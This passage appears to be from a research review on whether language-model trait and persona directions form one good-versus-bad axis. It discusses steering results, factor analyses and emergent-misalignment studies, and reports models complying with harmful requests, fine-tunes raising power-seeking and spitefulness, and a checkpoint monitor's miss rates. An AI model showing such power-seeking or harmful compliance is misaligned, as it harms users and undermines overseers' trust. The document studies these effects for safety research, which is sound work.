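Taking traits from personality psychology avoids the bias of a safety researcher's list. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* uses the Big Five, which include four desirable traits and one undesirable one, neuroticism. Agreeableness has cosines of 0.37 with openness, 0.33 with conscientiousness and 0.25 with extraversion, but −0.55 with neuroticism. Conscientiousness shows the same pattern, although its cosine with extraversion is only 0.04.

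If we reverse neuroticism so that every trait points towards its desirable end, all seven of these cosines are positive. Their average is 0.33, close to the 0.36 in the worked example of ten faults, even though nobody chose this list for its moral content. This is fairly good evidence that desirable traits resemble one another. But five traits are too few to tell whether the cause is desirability, pleasant tone or closeness to the default assistant, because an agreeable, conscientious and calm character has all three.

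*PERSONA* splits each of the Big Five into two opposed traits and extracts a direction for each trait. The directions for opposed traits have strongly negative cosines, which follows from how the traits are defined. The cosines between traits from different dimensions are more useful, and they do not all match the traits' desirability. *Nervous* and *careless*, both undesirable, have a cosine of 0.60, but the cosine between *careless* and the desirable trait *outgoing* is slightly higher.

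Extraversion is almost unrelated to conscientiousness in the first study but strongly resembles the opposite of conscientiousness in the second. Since both lists come from the same theory, the difference must lie in the models, the prompts or the exact definitions. *PERSONA* defines *careless* as spontaneous, flexible and comfortable with improvisation, which sounds more like a strength than a fault. Its definition of *self-interested* includes being competitive, sceptical and direct. Someone who rated these definitions instead of the trait names might judge both to be nearly neutral, and the similarity between *outgoing* and *careless* would then no longer be evidence against a good-versus-bad axis.

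*PERSONA* also tested whether steering with each trait made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comply with harmful requests more often. Without steering, the model complied with 25.3 per cent of them.

| Steering towards | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Inventive | 29.8% |
| Careless | 29.1% |
| Outgoing | 26.5% |
| Self-interested | 25.9% |
| Calm | 25.0% |
| Dependable | 24.9% |
| Compassionate | 24.1% |
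| Solitary | 24.0% |
| Nervous | 21.1% |
| Consistent | 20.5% |

The order of this table fits an axis from caution to adventurousness better than a moral axis, which would put the desirable traits at the bottom and the undesirable ones at the top. Inventiveness did the most harm, and nervousness made the model safer. Most of the differences are small. If the researchers used all 520 requests in the benchmark, each percentage has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so a gap of 4 points from the unsteered model could be chance. The gap of 9.3 points between *inventive* and *consistent* is less likely to be chance.

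Steering towards *self-interested*, the most clearly moral trait, raised the model's score for that trait only from 7.7 to 12.6 out of 100, while steering towards *careless* raised the *careless* score from 2.8 to 83.8. Because the steering barely made the model more self-interested, its small effect on harmful requests is almost no evidence about the effect of selfishness.

### Three factors in a mixed list

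Hunter and colleagues' list is the best suited to finding a good-versus-bad factor in behaviour, because it contains similar numbers of desirable and undesirable traits. They strengthened the traits with system prompts, worked examples, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. For the factor analysis, they kept the 19 of their 24 traits that correspond to established ideas in psychology. The table gives each trait's loading on its main factor, averaged over three models.

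| Factor | Traits |
|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism 0.86, claiming superintelligence 0.85, risk affinity 0.83, power-seeking 0.81, sycophancy 0.73, claiming sentience 0.54, resource acquisition 0.51 |
| 2 | Agreeableness 0.88, caring about the user 0.83, caring about animals 0.59, virtue ethics 0.50, neuroticism −0.43, spitefulness −0.44, punitiveness −0.68 |
| 3 | Honesty-humility 0.92, cooperation 0.78, deontological (rule-based) ethics 0.75 |

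Self-preservation and utilitarian ethics load only weakly on all three factors, which are nearly the same in each model.

Desirability is visible in every factor. The first consists of faults and a few doubtful traits, and the third consists of virtues. The second has all its desirable traits at one end and all its undesirable ones at the other. However, the desirable traits also sound warm and most of the undesirable ones sound harsh, so the second factor could be about tone instead. Sycophancy would help to decide which, but it falls mainly on the first factor, with narcissism and power-seeking. Evaluation therefore seems to be spread over several dimensions, as Geng and colleagues found with competence and warmth.

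The five traits left out of the factor analysis would have made it more informative. Three are close to neutral: caring about aesthetics, weighing up expected outcomes, and sticking to procedures. Including them could have shown whether any of the factors extends beyond morality. The fourth, certainty, is a matter of style, yet training for it lowered agreeableness by an average of 2.2 standard deviations (of the log-odds of the scores) across the three models, one of the largest side effects the researchers mention. The fifth, willingness to help with harmful requests, is as good a marker of bad behaviour as any trait in the battery, which makes it a strong candidate for the bad end of a moral axis.

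### Could the analysis have hidden a general factor?

Someone who believes in a single moral axis could reply that three features of this analysis make a general factor hard to find.

The researchers used varimax, which keeps factors uncorrelated and so can hide a general factor. If an oblique rotation showed that narcissism and similar traits correlate negatively with honesty-humility and similar traits, the three factors could share a higher-order good-versus-bad factor.

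The researchers also centred the data by subtracting the average change that each method of raising traits produced. Centring matters less here than it would for a one-sided list. Suppose that raising a desirable trait moves a model one unit towards "good", raising an undesirable one moves it one unit towards "bad", and raising any other trait moves it in neither direction. With ten undesirable and seven desirable traits among the 24, centring would remove only about 2 per cent of the sum of squares along the good-versus-bad axis.

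Failed runs make the loss larger. The researchers excluded 24 runs that did not raise the target trait enough. Half of these were attempts to raise agreeableness, honesty-humility, or care for users or animals, where the models presumably had little room to improve. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B failed for four desirable traits but only one undesirable trait, which leaves nine undesirable and three desirable traits among the successful runs. Centring those runs would remove about 16 per cent. A study can therefore lose desirable traits because the model already has them, or undesirable traits because the model refuses to show them.

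The filtering of test questions is probably the most serious of the three. Before the experiments, the researchers scored every reference answer on all the traits, not only the one it was written for. They replaced questions whose answers differed too much on more than one unintended trait. This was a sensible way to keep the same answer from counting as evidence of several traits and making them correlate. But if the faults had a common cause, we would expect some questions to bring out many of them at once, and the filter removes such questions. It resembles Bäckström and Björklund's neutral rewording, which shrank the general factor in human questionnaires. Repeating the analysis with the original questions and an oblique rotation would show how much difference these choices made.

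### When training on a virtue makes a model worse

Some of Hunter and colleagues' results do not depend on the factor analysis, so rotation and centring cannot explain them. For example, fine-tuning on cooperation increased compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, while agreeableness and caring about the user each fell by 0.52. If traits moved together along one moral axis, training on a virtue should have had the opposite effects.

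One explanation is that cooperation is not always a virtue. The harmful requests are for help in hurting or sabotaging someone, and a model that has learned to cooperate with people may comply with these too. Raters might rate cooperation less favourably in an AI assistant than in a colleague.

Another explanation is drift, the researchers' name for changes that happen whatever trait they train. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average fine-tuning run raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 and lowered caring about the user by 0.99. The cooperation figures are averages over three models, so the two sets of numbers are not strictly comparable. But if the other models drift similarly, cooperation itself would account for only about 0.28 of the 0.84 rise in compliance, and a model trained on it would care about users more than the average fine-tuned model does. The cooperation result is therefore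 weaker evidence against a moral axis than it first appears.

The spitefulness results are better evidence against a single moral axis. Such an axis would predict a clear rise in spitefulness after training on narcissism, resource acquisition or power-seeking, but the changes were −0.05, −0.17 and +0.12. Training on spitefulness, however, raised compliance with harmful requests by 1.2, punitiveness by 0.65 and power-seeking by 0.43. Similarly, training on honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training on narcissism lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08. A single axis can't explain effects that run in only one direction, unless some traits were already at the end of their scales and couldn't move further.

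These behavioural results did not carry over well to activations. In an earlier version of the study, which had six behavioural factors, only empathy reappeared above chance in the activation shifts. We therefore cannot infer that trait directions have three factors because behaviour does, or that behaviour has only one factor because trait directions have one large component.

### Hundreds of roles and hundreds of traits

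Lu and colleagues began with roles instead of traits and used Claude Sonnet 4 to help draw up a list of 275, ranging from *gamer* to *oracle* and *hive*. In all three models they studied, the first component has roles such as *evaluator*, *reviewer* and *consultant* at one end and fantastical or romantic roles such as *bard*, *ghost* and *leviathan* at the other. The roles' positions on this component correlate above 0.92 between any two of the models.

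This component is hard to interpret as moral, because a bard is no worse a person than a consultant. The researchers also checked where each model's ordinary responses, the default assistant, fall on a scale where 0 and 1 are the two most extreme roles. The default assistant was only 0.03 from one end of the first component, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine. This supports their view that the first component measures similarity to the assistant.

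The choice of roles can still affect the first component. The list includes many ghosts, hives and sea monsters, so its roles vary widely from ordinary to fantastical. All three models received this same list. Their agreement shows that they represent these roles similarly, but a list of occupations might have produced a different first component. Lu and colleagues recommend defining the axis directly, as the difference between the default assistant and the average role, because a model's first component may not always match that axis.

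Their analysis of 240 traits only partly matches the role analysis. The traits at the two ends of its first component differ between models, but the combined summary in the main text hides this. The last column compares the five traits at each end with the five most similar and the five least similar to the model's default.

| Model | One end | Other end | Traits shared with the default's lists |
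|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | methodical, calm, conscientious, moderate, structuralist | edgy, whimsical, mercurial, zealous, goofy | 5 and 1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | calm, solemn, serious, methodical, conscientious | mercurial, edgy, temperamental, irreverent, manic | 0 and 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | diplomatic, supportive, conscientious, strategic, earnest | flippant, impulsive, visceral, petty, bitter | 3 and 2 |

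Two random sets of five from 240 traits would share 0.1 traits on average, so the component is related to the default assistant in every model. In Gemma, all five traits match at one end. In Qwen, the traits most like the default are *pensive*, *educational*, *meticulous*, *earnest* and *generous*. None of these is among the five traits at the calm end of the component.

Lu and colleagues label the component as running from regulated to reactive in Gemma and Qwen, and from agreeable to antagonistic in Llama. Only Llama's version looks much like good versus bad. The other two run from calm to excitable, with traits such as *solemn* at the calm end and *whimsical* at the excitable end, and neither trait is clearly good or bad.

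In Qwen, the most obviously moral words appear in the third component. For traits, it runs from *benevolent*, *forgiving* and *empathetic* to *cynical* and *callous*, although *erudite* and *specialized* are also at the callous end. For roles, it runs from *caregiver* and *healer* to *saboteur* and *smuggler*. Reporting only the first component would have left out these contrasts. Rating how desirable each of the 240 traits is would show which direction tracks desirability best, and whether that direction is close to any one component.

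### Defaults and desirability

The 17 clinician traits in Zeng and colleagues' study are of little use for separating desirability from similarity to the assistant, because both models' defaults matched the psychologist's judgments on all but one. The exception was an exploratory stance, which the psychologist called desirable only in moderation and which neither model showed by default.

The clinician list does separate desirability from tone. Several of its undesirable traits are pleasant, such as premature reassurance, excessive validation and over-intimacy, while others are cold, such as rigidly following a protocol. Neither model showed either kind by default, so a pleasant tone alone did not make a trait part of a model's usual behaviour. However, a single psychologist made these judgments, and gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models under study, scored the responses.

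In the non-clinical trait lists, the models lacked some desirable traits by default. All eight traits of a primary-school teacher are desirable, but neither model was creative and playful by default, and Qwen3-8B was not passionate either. Qwen also showed only three of the 19 general traits by default. People usually like seven of those 19 (humour, optimism, charisma, openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness), so Qwen lacked at least four well-liked traits by default.

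Traits such as playfulness and charisma could therefore help separate desirability from similarity to the assistant. Zeng and colleagues did not run a component analysis, but their traits would be suitable for one.

The other main finding is that steering mostly strengthens exaggerated and undesirable styles. This is partly a result of measuring gains in score. A trait that already scores 90 out of 100 can gain at most 10 points, so traits that a model shows by default can never rank high. Among the traits with room to grow, the ranking follows the good-versus-bad division less closely than the finding suggests. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest gain was for hyperbole and the second largest was for being creative and playful, ahead of excessive validation and sycophancy.

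### Evidence that starts from training data

Emergent misalignment does not seem to depend on a trait list. Several studies have found similar directions or parts in models trained on different harmful data, which looks like independent evidence of a common "bad" direction.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews this evidence and its limits. In the strongest experiment, removing one direction from the activations at every layer reduced a model's rate of misaligned answers from 17 to 0.25 per cent. Removing the same direction only from the fine-tuning update reduced the rate to 13 per cent. The direction is therefore important for the behaviour, but most of the update's effect does not come from writing that direction into the activations directly. Later layers may produce the direction from something else.

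All the fine-tuned models in that evidence also started from the same released model. Their agreement shows that different harmful datasets change that model in similar ways, but other models might represent misbehaviour differently. As the researchers who found the direction acknowledge, a single direction that works well does not rule out a representation with several dimensions.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looks for shared attention heads instead of shared directions. It compares three harmful fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ranks the heads in each by how much they contributed. Three of the top five were in the same places in every fine-tune, and activations from one model's heads could partly replace those from another's. That is more than chance would produce. But Izawa and colleagues found three heads in a larger Qwen model that contributed heavily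 to humour and passion as well as evil, so shared heads may have nothing to do with badness.

These studies use a list of training sets instead of a list of traits, and it is usually one-sided. Insecure code, dangerous medical advice and reckless financial tips are all harmful, so anything else they have in common will look like misalignment. For example, a model trained on any of them also learns to give confident, inappropriate answers and moves away from its original training. Harmless datasets serve as controls, as neutral traits do in a trait set.

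Nghiem and colleagues used seven datasets, six from work on misalignment and one of ordinary maths problems. In Llama and Gemma, training on the maths moved the model in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice. Nearly every dataset's shift had a cosine of about 0.98 with the dominant axis, which runs from harmlessness and helpfulness towards power-seeking. The harmful datasets moved the model further. In Mistral and Qwen, the harmless datasets also moved the model in a somewhat different direction.

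Distance along the dominant axis is not a reliable sign of danger. Two Llama models had moved almost equally far, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0 per cent of the time and the other 29.2 per cent. The researchers could distinguish such cases by using all seven traits together. A monitor based on the full set missed 1.8 per cent of dangerous checkpoints (saved stages of training) and wrongly flagged 2.0 per cent of safe ones. It did better than a monitor based on the dominant axis alone, so some of the information about misalignment lies outside that axis.

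### Selection among the behaviours measured afterwards

Even with balanced training data, researchers must choose which behaviours to measure after training, and this choice can bring the original problem back. Nghiem and colleagues describe every shift in terms of seven traits related to alignment. A model that became more long-winded or theatrical would still appear in their analysis as a change in honesty, harmlessness or power-seeking, because the analysis includes only alignment-related traits.

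The usual measure of emergent misalignment is narrower still. It is the percentage of answers that a judge scores below 30 for alignment. A boast about ruling the world and advice to take a dangerous dose of medicine both count as misaligned, so readers cannot tell from the percentage whether the behaviour has one dimension or several.

Scores with an upper and a lower limit cause another problem. A chat model starts out near zero on most faults and near 100 on most virtues, as the baseline scores in *PERSONA* illustrate, so almost any disturbance will make it look worse. For example, if fine-tuning had no moral effect but made a tenth of the model's responses so erratic that they scored 50 on every trait, the model's average scores would rise on most faults and fall on most virtues.

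| Trait | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 11.9 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 45.9 |
| Inventive | 63.3 | 62.0 |
| Compassionate | 90.8 | 86.7 |
| Dependable | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Calm | 96.1 | 91.5 |

All three faults increase, while compassion, dependability and calmness decrease and the two traits that began near the middle hardly change. Someone who measured only the faults would see them rise together. If they also measured the virtues, they would see them fall, and the evidence for a moral axis would look even stronger. Only the two traits that began near the middle show that the change is a general loss of consistency.

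Hunter and colleagues tested for this effect. The average drift of Qwen3.5-9B correlates at 0.88 with the difference between that model and its base version. The correlation falls to 0.72 after controlling for each trait's starting score, and so for any general pull towards the middle of the scale. That pull therefore explains part of the drift, and most of the rest looks like a return towards the base model.

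They also fine-tuned each model on three datasets meant to teach no particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this lowered caring about the user by 0.34 and slightly increased compliance with harmful requests. Anyone who compared a harmful fine-tune only with the untouched model would attribute these changes to the harmful content. Subtracting the effect of a harmless fine-tune of similar size gives a fairer estimate of that content's effect.

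A study of emergent misalignment can draw the behaviours it measures from a trait pool, as a component analysis can with its traits. It could score each fine-tuned model on a balanced sample that includes neutral traits and traits with middling baseline scores, then correlate the changes with desirability ratings. If harmful training raises faults and lowers virtues more than harmless training does, after adjusting for the traits' starting scores, and does not change neutral traits, a moral name for the common direction is justified. If harmful training also makes the model more theatrical, whimsical and inclined to speak in riddles, the model has probably just moved away from its usual character.
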